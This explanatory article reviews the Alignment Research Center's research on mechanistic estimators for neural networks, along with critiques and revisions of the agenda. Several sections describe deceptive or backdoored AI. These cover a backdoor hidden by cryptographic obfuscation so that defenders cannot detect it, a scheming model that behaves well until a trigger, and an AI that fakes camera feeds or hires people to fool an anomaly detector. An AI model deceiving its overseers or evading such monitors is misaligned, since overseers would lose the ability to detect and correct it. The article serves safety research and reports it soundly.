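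Mixing in samples, which had helped in Phase 1, did little for 504aldo. The combination had to reduce the variance of sampling by a factor of at least 33 to justify the computation, but the best achievable factor was 1.5. A simpler mixture helped a weaker method. The entry in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) weighted covariance propagation at three quarters and sampling at one quarter. It scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, about a quarter better than its baseline but more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's score.

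The AI model Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose what to explore, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. Other entrants quickly adopted the published program, and one commenter counted 13 exact copies on the leaderboard. The number of high-ranking entries that used cumulant propagation is therefore weak evidence that people arrived at it independently.

The contest supports the theory's account of when each approach works. Sampling did better on a deep, fairly narrow network, and cumulant propagation on a wide one. But ARC had hoped for a method that could cope with depth. Phase 2 used a wider network, which avoided much of that problem, so the results don't show that anyone has solved it.

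Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and one participant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The scores above are from the public leaderboards. The final ranking could differ, because AIcrowd planned to run each team's chosen program on new networks. In September the leading entries used less compute and were slightly more accurate than 504aldo's, and 504aldo didn't know how they worked. Winners have to release their code under an open-source licence to collect a prize, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

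## The unsolved step from random to trained networks

The networks in the contest and in the theorems of Wu and colleagues all have random weights. Networks are useful only after training, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs estimators that keep working as the weights change. In its post on the result, ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator for random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the explanation π each time training adjusts the weights. ARC doesn't have such a rule and expects finding one to be much harder than the base case was.

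### What training changes

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because complicated relationships among many neurons are weak there. Training can make some of these relationships strong if that lowers the loss.

Suppose ten neurons in a trained network each output 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the tenth always equals the product of the other nine. Any nine of them are independent, so every cumulant that links nine or fewer different neurons is zero, as it would be if all ten were unrelated. The link shows up only in the tenth-order cumulant. Suppose also that a neuron in the next layer fires only when all ten are 1. It would fire on 1 input in 1,024 if the ten were unrelated, but it fires on 1 in 512 because the tenth is always 1 when the other nine are. If the tenth equalled minus the product instead, the neuron would never fire.

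An estimator could correct for this if it tracked the right high-order relationships between neurons. It can't track them all, because a layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ different groups of ten. Hilton suspects that π could specify which ones to track, and that an algorithm could update π a little at each step of training.

### A wide network with one trained layer

ARC has tried this on one simple kind of trained network. In its November 2025 post on competing with sampling, Neyman describes a network with a very wide hidden layer and a single output. The first layer's weights are random, and training sets only the second layer's weights, a list v with one number for each hidden neuron.

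ARC split the problem into two parts. The first is to find an estimator that, given a suitable π, matches sampling for every possible v, on average over the random first layer. The second is to find a fast algorithm that produces π from the full record of the training run.

Cumulant propagation doesn't work here because the high-order cumulants are the largest for some choices of v. ARC instead approximates f(x), the output neuron's value before its nonlinear step, by a polynomial in the inputs and arranges the coefficients in tables, one for each degree. The table for degree d has d dimensions, each with one position per input. ARC can then calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of f by multiplying copies of these tables together and adding up the results. For example, if f is 3x₁ + 4x₂, the only table is (3, 4), and multiplying each entry by itself and adding the results gives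 the variance, 3² + 4² = 25.

ARC puts the tables in π, where they fit as long as the number of neurons in the hidden layer exceeds the number of samples the estimator has to compete with. With 10 inputs, the tables up to degree five contain 111,110 numbers, far fewer than the million entries a list v might have. ARC believes it can learn the tables while v is training.

Adding up the products is harder, because the sum has infinitely many terms. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still working on ways to combine the tables efficiently and to recognise terms too small to matter.

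Unlike the random problems ARC had solved, this one needs an explanation. But the tables mostly restate f in a form that is easier to average, which is practical only because f has few inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the degree-five table alone would have 10¹⁵ entries. Neyman called the setting fairly narrow and listed deeper networks, narrower hidden layers and training both layers as possible next steps. He also thought the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity.

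### Treating trained weights as a random draw

More broadly, ARC wants to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw. Suppose training leaves a 256 × 256 weight matrix that consists of random noise plus one strong pattern, made by multiplying each number in one list of 256 by each number in another. The pattern takes 512 numbers to describe, while the whole matrix has 65,536. π would contain the 512 numbers, and the estimator would treat everything else as random. The problem would then be about a typical network from that distribution, which is easier than a problem about one particular network.

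ARC has made some progress on a simple version of this step. It can't yet solve the half-space problem for trained directions, but it believes it can handle directions drawn from a distribution with one special axis, apart from some details.

In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview, Winer relates this idea to two measures of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits. But the coin flips have no structure, so Kolmogorov complexity alone can't measure structure.

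Sophistication is meant to measure a string's structure separately from its randomness. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a random member. For example, a million-bit string in which every second bit copies the one before it and the rest are coin flips has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500,000 bits. Its sophistication is tiny, because a very short program can specify the set of all strings with this copying pattern, which is the string's only structure. The rest of the description, about 500,000 bits, only picks out one member of the set at random.

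Any surprising property of a network's weights lowers their Kolmogorov complexity. If only one string in 1,024 has some property, a program can identify the right one by its position in a list of the strings that have it, which saves about ten bits. But the program might take longer than the age of the universe to run, which would make it useless to an estimator. ARC therefore wants measures that also limit computing time.

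Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned entirely by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but only by repeating the whole training process. Winer suggests that π might consist of a series of programs, starting with this one, each longer and faster than the last.

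This is still closer to a research direction than a method. Winer calls many of the ideas half-baked and writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks that finding good toy examples would be a huge step forward and that continuing to fail to find them would be "a huge red flag".

Hilton had already pointed out that compressing the weights can't be quite right. A network might begin by putting its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The rest of the network would then depend on the structure of the function's output, which a description of the weights might not capture.

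### What a finished network can hide

It would be simpler to find π by examining the finished network, but ARC has a theoretical reason to doubt that this will always work. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger. A footnote dates Christiano's share of the work to before April 2024. The paper defines defence as a game:

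1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions. Every function in the class outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in sampling.)
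4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has the function's full description, can run it on other inputs, and must say which pair it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ. The defender has to judge a particular input because other researchers had shown that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who has only the model.

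The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, defence can be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. An attacker who knew the trigger could make f output 1 on the trigger and f* output 1 on another random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a random input and a function that outputs 1 on an unrelated random input, so it could only guess.

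If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of losing depends almost entirely on ε and the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, and never has to exceed one half.

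For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker can change one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs, and learns a new function from these examples. The sample has about a four in five chance of containing none of the inputs the attacker changed, so the new function will usually give the original answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender reports a backdoor.

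This method can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm, so defence is efficient. Defence can also be efficient when learning isn't. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, but any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker then has no valid f* to choose, so defence is trivial.

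Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching left or right, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. The defence flags any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf.

To see why this works, suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the backdoor may change the output on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. f and f* differ on every input that matches the trigger on the bits either tree checks on the way to the trigger's leaf. For those inputs to be rare enough, the depths of the trigger's leaves in the two trees must add up to at least 60. But if the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more. The trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly deeper than 30, which makes the trigger detectable.

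The depth check takes about as long as running the tree once, and it never runs the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it uses how the tree produces its answer. They have few other examples. An obvious extension to logical formulas, looking for a gate that receives an unlikely combination of inputs, can fail. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every gate in the formula receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone simplifies the formula.

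### Obfuscation and the plan to watch training

No efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that behave identically. Most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible.

The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have a secret key, K. The original circuit is an obfuscated version of this function with K built in. To make the backdoored circuit, the attacker replaces K with a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger. The circuit stores a separate, wrong answer for the trigger.

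To prove that the defender can't detect this, Christiano and colleagues consider a third circuit, which has the punctured key but stores the right answer. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in whether the stored answer is right, and to anyone without K, the right answer looks like a random bit. An efficient defender can therefore do barely better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

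The game is an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the backdoored one to a deceptive model, and the trigger to an input on which it stops cooperating. The analogy is imperfect because deception doesn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues were also dissatisfied with defences based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

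They thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction but could quite plausibly produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense. However, developers have a record of the training process. In the proof, a defender with K could easily calculate the right answer for the trigger and see that the circuit's answer is wrong. Winer uses the same reasoning to defend ARC's plan to build π while watching training, which he thinks is necessary for any method that has to withstand deliberate obfuscation.

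This is a good argument for keeping the training record, but to use the record, ARC would still need an algorithm that finds the structure in it. A defender who has K knows what K is for, whereas a large training run consists of a vast number of small, unlabelled adjustments.

The plan also requires someone to build the explanation from the start of training. Matolcsi said a company might only be further training a base model it had made years earlier. He thought this could be fatal to ARC's plans, or that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

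### AlgZoo

ARC has also studied trained networks small enough for people to analyse by hand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (individual weights), which ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has most studied the recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step.

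| Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Over 99.99% | Much more efficient | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | About as efficient | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | No |

For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy from its weights. Hilton compares the estimate with sampling and also uses surprise accounting, which measures how much remains unexplained. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as ten bits of surprise, whether it occurs within the explanation or remains after it. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to it.

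The 10-parameter network compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its output depends on which side of a boundary the pair falls, and the boundary should be the line where x₀ equals x₁. ARC worked out from the weights that the actual boundary is very slightly off, giving an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. Finding this error rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation contained about 40 bits of surprise, which Hilton thought was plausibly the amount of selection in training.

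ARC understood the task well enough to build a perfect network of the same size by hand. One of its two hidden neurons ends up with x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other with x₀ − x₁ if that is positive, so the answer is easy to read off.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked nearly every case separately. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for the 32-parameter network. Checking cases is hopeless for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable function. For example, two neurons together track the largest number so far, with one holding the previous maximum and the other holding the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Other neurons approximately track the maximum with one position left out.

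Hilton used this idea to design a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate. But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding of that network into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Hilton wrote that matching sampling on the trained network would be a major research breakthrough, and invited others to try.

At least two readers of the post made some progress. One found a simple formula that closely predicts the activity of four neurons from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest one appeared. The reader called this far from a complete explanation because it was only partly clear how the weights produced the pattern. Another reader noticed that the network was 100% accurate if every input except the two largest was set to zero. ARC asked whether this analysis could become an estimate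 of accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader made further progress but didn't post an estimate in that exchange.

A few months later, ARC could estimate the average output of random networks with about 330,000 weights, but it had no comparable result for this trained network, which has 432. The networks also differ in width and architecture. The random networks were wide, and cumulant propagation performs poorly on narrow ones. Recurrent networks reuse their weights, which lets complicated structure develop even when the weights are random, and Neyman expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. AlgZoo is therefore strong evidence that ARC can't yet explain trained networks, but weaker evidence about how much of the difficulty comes from training.

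### Matolcsi's doubts about finding explanations

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He wrote that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it about zero. ARC told readers of its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* that his posts would help them understand the objections.

Matolcsi doubted that every surprising fact has a short explanation. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture that, for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi thought it awkward for an alignment agenda to depend on the belief that the conjecture either was false or had a simple explanation that everyone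 had missed.

Matolcsi was even more worried about deciding what to explain. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory of gravity. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But an algorithm that looked for such explanations might use all its compute rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and never check whether the model was deceiving anyone. ARC called this problem capacity allocation, and he saw no plan for solving it.

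One commenter replied that training has the same problem and solves it automatically. A model doesn't need a rule for which facts to memorise and which to derive, because training reduces the loss. A well-designed measure of explanations might lead to the same choices. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. He wrote that training doesn't necessarily remove scheming, whereas the search for explanations would have to uncover scheming reliably even when that made no difference to the model's performance.

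An ARC researcher, apparently Hilton, agreed in 2025 that explaining everything sounded incredibly daunting, but still thought it was a promising target. He thought ARC's top priority should be to identify concrete points of disagreement and test them.

In a 2026 comment, someone who appears to be Christiano wrote that ARC now had much clearer and bolder answers to most of these questions, though he wasn't sure Matolcsi would find them more comforting. ARC no longer has to decide which of a model's behaviours deserve an explanation, because π is now meant to cover all the structure that training puts into the model.

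ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world an explanation can take as given. Matolcsi had asked how an explanation could cover a model that uses a Python interpreter or searches the internet. Christiano answered that it could take simple facts as given, such as that a calculator gives correct results. Another simple fact is that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which takes up very few of a model's parameters. But the claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts shouldn't accept it as a fact about the data.

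Matolcsi also worried about explanations that rely on someone's goals. People expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. But if a diamond appears on camera because a competent AI wants it to appear there, the AI could be protecting the diamond or tampering with the camera. Christiano agreed that this is a danger when an AI system hands the job to another AI that it has built. He wrote that ARC's methods would not guarantee that the new system was aligned, though they might help the first one to align it. His reply doesn't settle how much an explanation may rely on goals.

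One of Matolcsi's complaints was that ARC had no clear idea of what a satisfactory explanation would look like. ARC's later work answers this well with the matching sampling principle, which provides a test. The revised plan also removes the capacity problem in theory, but only by committing ARC to explain every computational behaviour. Matolcsi had written that he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. AlgZoo provides such networks, but ARC hasn't announced a method that explains several of them.

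### Vaintrob's change of mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, who contributed an early version of one of the backdoor paper's defences, spent about three months on a work trial at ARC in 2024. He left thinking the agenda rested on a confusion. ARC wanted a single formal language for logical proofs and statistical estimates, but he saw no reason for one to exist. He pointed out that chemists and information theorists both study DNA, but that this doesn't mean a grand theory unites their fields.

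He later changed his mind after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him. Suppose a circuit always outputs 0. The reason might be statistical, for example if an output of 1 requires a hundred random-looking bits to match a particular pattern. Or the circuit might output 1 only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, in which case a full explanation has to include the fact that the hypothesis is true. Explaining surprising circuits in general therefore requires both kinds of reasoning.

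Vaintrob still expected any very general version of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof in a given logical system and cryptography can hide the reason for a behaviour from anyone without the key. He doubted that heuristic arguments would help much against deception that relied on cryptography. He wanted ARC to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems and experiments, and he recommended methods from statistical physics.

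ARC has since moved in that direction by solving estimation problems one at a time, which partly answers Vaintrob's complaint that the field had too few exciting results. His point about cryptography still stands, and the backdoor paper supports it. ARC's only general answer to that point is to watch training, which it hasn't yet shown to work even on a small network.

### Since June 2026

ARC doesn't appear to have published an estimator for trained nonlinear networks since Winer's overview. His June post was still the newest on ARC's blog in mid-November, and the blog had no finished solution to the two-layer problem. The December paper by Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues comes closest, with an estimator for a series of linear operations that would also work on operations chosen by training. But a network with only linear steps can do no more than a single matrix can, and the difficulties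 of cumulant propagation come from the nonlinear steps.

Other researchers have also turned away from complete explanations of trained networks. On 3 December, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now focused more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wanted explanations that people could understand, which ARC doesn't require, so the team's decision is only indirect evidence about ARC's chances.

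In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts less than even odds on the claim that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a neural network means training it. The history of mathematics gives him some hope, since people have been able to explain by hand most of the patterns they found by hand.

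He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and extending the method to models trained on real-world data. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months of his announcement, which means by about August 2027.

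## Which of the original goals remain

In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists the most ambitious goals he now sets for ARC, which are about explaining trained models and using the explanations to address questions that can't be answered by sampling. The list leaves out eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem ARC began with, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC chose in 2022 as its way of solving ELK. ARC has postponed both while it works on the estimator they would depend on, but it hasn't announced that it has dropped either one.

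The table shows how ARC treated five goals on five dates. "Active" means ARC presented the goal as current work or as the purpose of that work. "Deferred" means ARC still wanted to reach the goal but had set it aside. A dash means the goal had no clear status.

| Goal | 2022 paper | Hilton, late 2024 | Neyman, November 2025 | Winer, June 2026 | Christiano, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | Active | Active, one of two central problems | – | – | Deferred |
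| Anomaly detection | Active | Active, preferred route to ELK | Deferred | Deferred, "optional" | Deferred |
| Safe distillation | – | Active, as a variant of anomaly detection | – | – | – |
| Low probability estimation | Active, in an earlier form | Active | Active, main use | Active, main use | Active, within a wider aim |
| General estimator | Active, main subject | Active | Active, through the matching sampling principle | Active | Active, main aim |

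The 2022 column also reflects blog posts by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from late that year, one of which described anomaly detection as ARC's current approach. According to Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in his 2025 series, ARC thought anomaly detection would require safe distillation, so the two probably have the same status. Outsiders may not have noticed the change. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, describes sampling as ARC's current benchmark but still lists anomaly detection and low probability estimation side by side as the uses.

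### How the plan narrowed

In late 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still had a single plan that included every original goal. Hilton's overview for ARC divided alignment into two central problems, ELK and keeping a model aligned on unfamiliar inputs. Low probability estimation would help with unfamiliar inputs, anomaly detection would help with both problems, and heuristic explanations would make both methods possible. Hilton also said that ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its original ELK report.

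By November 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was concentrating on one of two obstacles to training a model against a catastrophe detector. Neyman's post for ARC that month is about estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. It covers the other obstacle, that a smarter model could fool the detector, in a footnote, where anomaly detection still had a specific role.

In that footnote, an anomaly detector A returns 1 when the catastrophe detector C returns 0 (no catastrophe) for an unusual reason. Developers would train the model to keep the larger of the two outputs as low as possible on average. If the model stole the diamond and fooled C, C would return 0 but A would return 1, so the model would still get the full penalty. The plan assumes C is good enough that a model can fool it only by deliberately working out how.

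In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview, Winer listed five ingredients of ARC's plan and marked only anomaly detection as optional. He wrote that it was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to understand why models achieve a low loss. He thought a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But he couldn't begin to say how it would work, and he didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic. Filan and Xu had discussed the hope of defining an anomaly mathematically three years earlier, but according to Winer, nobody had turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

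If ARC does without anomaly detection, it needs another measure of good behaviour that a capable model can't fool. Another of Winer's ingredients is meant to be such a measure. It is a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, and it may be slow and impractical. ARC had spent very little time on it recently, and Winer called it the most neglected part of the agenda.

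Winer's preferred version is an AI that keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. The AI would have to make the world better in the user's eventual opinion, without manipulating that opinion. This is close to ELK's original problem of telling a safe diamond from a faked picture of one, so ARC still faces that problem even though its plan leaves ELK out. A commenter on Hilton's overview had asked why it didn't cover questions such as what counts as generalising correctly. Winer hoped to start work on this soon, but expected it to be years before ARC could test any solution, which is a long time given Christiano's forecasts of how soon superintelligence could arrive.

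### The "more limited dream"

ARC's researchers had begun to justify the work without relying on its original uses before the change of target became public. In a 2025 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher, apparently Hilton, wrote that in the short term ARC was more focused on "the more limited dream of heuristic arguments for neural networks". He regarded anomaly detection and low probability estimation as proofs of concept that ARC might revise. He personally thought the best case for the agenda was that such a framework would be useful in general, and he compared it to having a complete human understanding of a network.

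ARC had also become less attached to particular properties of the estimator. Commenting on Hilton's overview, Vaintrob objected that ARC had based its whole plan on heuristic explanations without strong evidence that they were the right foundation. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells. Hilton called the comment probably the best critique the agenda had received. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical kind of explanation, but he thought ARC had focused too much on the specific properties an estimator should satisfy.

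ARC still aimed for the estimator after adopting the matching sampling principle. Neyman wrote that the 2022 paper used "heuristic" for what he now called "mechanistic", which he thought conveyed the aim slightly better. The goal has grown in one respect, since ARC no longer accepts brute facts about purely computational systems.

ARC also narrowed its goals by postponing work on real-world data. The researcher who had described the limited dream conceded to Matolcsi that realistic uses would depend on such data, and suggested working on that problem to some extent alongside formal explanations. Christiano has since chosen to set real-world data mostly aside until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

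Winer's overview includes a rough plan for such data. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC would have to measure it. Winer considers this safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, whereas training may have shaped a model's weights to do so. ARC could therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as it deduced the model's behaviour from its weights.

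This could also improve accuracy, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network computes x², and x follows a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 1. The true average of x² is 2. Averaging the network's outputs on 100 samples gives an expected squared error of 0.06. Using the same samples only to estimate the mean of x, then calculating the average of x² from that estimate, gives about 0.04. Real data rarely follow a known formula like this. Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on the problem but had recently turned it into a series of well-defined technical questions.

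### What stayed the same

ARC has consistently aimed to prevent deceptive alignment. In 2022 it hoped to notice when a model that had behaved well in training began to act for a different reason. In 2026 Winer still wanted to flag deceptive alignment and train it away, and Christiano's example of what an explanation could reveal was a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The main change is that ARC now plans to estimate dangerous behaviour in advance and train the model until the estimate is low, whereas its original anomaly detector would have examined each input after deployment.

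The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s advert for researchers who can start by the end of 2026 still describes its overall agenda as the one in the ELK report, which is to train systems to "honestly report their internal beliefs". This is weak evidence of ARC's current priorities, because ARC left other old material in the advert. In mid-2026, ARC's front page described its current work as producing formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks, with helpful and honest models as the eventual aim.

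### Matolcsi's objections to anomaly detection

Matolcsi's main objection built on a problem Christiano had raised in 2022, that an unusual event needn't be bad. Suppose the training examples for the diamond vault never involve nanobots. Then a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason unlike any in the examples. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that a detector could accept this and still flag tampering with the cameras.

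His colleagues agreed that such strange events would cause false alarms, but expected them to be rarer than he did. He thought an alarm might go off whenever a robber used a slightly different type of drill. He admitted that the disagreement might not mean much, because ARC had no algorithm whose mistakes they could try to predict.

ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose an AI guarding a diamond has faked the pictures from two cameras. If half of its actions hadn't happened, one camera might show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI has really protected the diamond, removing half of its actions might let a robber steal it, but the cameras would still agree. ARC could therefore use a model to predict what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and treat any disagreement as a sign of tampering.

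Matolcsi thought this was clever but could lead to both false alarms and missed tampering. An honest AI might be defending the two cameras against a robber who wants to tamper with them. With half of its actions removed, it would defend only one camera, so the cameras would show different things and the alarm would go off. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution. A dishonest AI could hire people to do the tampering. Removing part of its hiring plan would probably leave either both cameras tampered with or neither, so they would still match and the alarm would not go off.

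In the case of the hired tamperers, ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, perhaps including the part that says the people will tamper with the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of why honest protection succeeds might include the fact that gravity is constant, and he had no idea whether the predicted pictures would still make sense if that fact were removed. Checking every combination of actions would also take exponential time (a plan of 30 actions has over a billion combinations), but he expected an efficient search to avoid this.

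Matolcsi also doubted that the proposal had much to do with heuristic explanations, because researchers can already add noise to a model's activations and look for signs of tampering. He considered these experiments very promising, but thought ARC had added the idea to its agenda only after realising that its original method failed on unfamiliar events.

Safe distillation avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly, because a trusted slow model defines the right answer. Matolcsi was pessimistic about it too. Suppose the fast model is a neural network that plays chess well, and the slow one is minimax, which searches every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's neurons to parts of that enormous search. Without such a match, it is unclear how ARC could tell when the network was about to play badly on purpose.

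Matolcsi also worried that a scheming model's betrayal might not look abnormal, since scheming would be the usual reason for its good behaviour too. He added that the model might have taken small harmful actions unnoticed during training, in which case the explanation of its normal behaviour would already include some sabotage.

ARC has only partly answered these objections. False alarms were among those that most worried the researcher who described the limited dream, and he offered no solution. In the comments on his return post, Christiano described another approach that avoids some of the difficulty. ARC's estimator would calculate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects this chance to jump when a model starts trying to take over, whether or not scheming is its usual reason for acting. The honest nanobots should cause no alarm,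 because an investigation would find the diamond safe.

This doesn't help if a model takes over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano suggested asking what people would discover if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thought reliable answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants but would be far from bulletproof. Eventually, ARC would have to define the diamond as whatever causes the patterns that the cameras record. He has some ideas for doing this but says they are far from complete. ELK therefore remains unsolved, and ARC has put it after nearly everything else.

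### Christiano's bet that explanations exist

Christiano wants ARC to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave elsewhere, and then train the network to improve the predicted behaviour. The plan depends first on his claim that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, a claim he calls philosophically bold.

Christiano bases this view on the record of mathematics and physics. A simple search procedure that was expected to solve 1% of a set of random logic puzzles might solve 99%, or simulated billiard balls that were expected to spread evenly over a table might gather more on one side. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough to deduce roughly the right result. By contrast, anyone can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a certain type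 of maths problem, but nobody can deduce the rate from its weights. He thinks the model is more complicated than the systems people have explained, but not different in kind.

This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from systems that people found interesting enough to study for a long time. It also doesn't settle possible exceptions, such as the Hadamard conjecture, which Matolcsi raised.

In a footnote, Christiano wrote that ARC also believed something stronger, that on every problem mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best method based on observation. This closely resembles the conjecture about always beating sampling, which ARC said in December was almost certainly false. His basic claim could still be true, because an estimator that only matches sampling could still have a good explanation behind it, but the result is a reason to be less confident about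 how far that claim extends.

### His bet that finding them is affordable

Christiano thinks his second bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, is less than 50% likely to be right. People have explained by hand the mathematical patterns they found by hand. He hopes that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights in training, can similarly be used to explain the far more complex behaviour it produces.

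The history of mathematics is weaker evidence here because it shows only that people usually find an explanation eventually, sometimes long after they noticed the pattern. ARC needs explaining a model to take about as much computation as training it, even when training took an enormous amount. Christiano describes this as a hypothesis about how the computation needed to find and explain things grows, and nobody has yet measured that growth for trained networks.

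One commenter thought this sounded like a bet that P equals NP. Christiano replied that the approach might well fail, but that it wasn't really related to P versus NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find any short answer that it can quickly check. ARC has the more specific goal of finding an explanation while watching training happen, using about as much computation as the training itself.

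Christiano also said he is prepared to abandon a method if the resources needed to find explanations grow faster than those needed for training. ARC doesn't plan to settle for rough explanations of larger models, because it wants to capture all the structure they learn. He acknowledged that ARC can't yet do this even for the simplest networks, and said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

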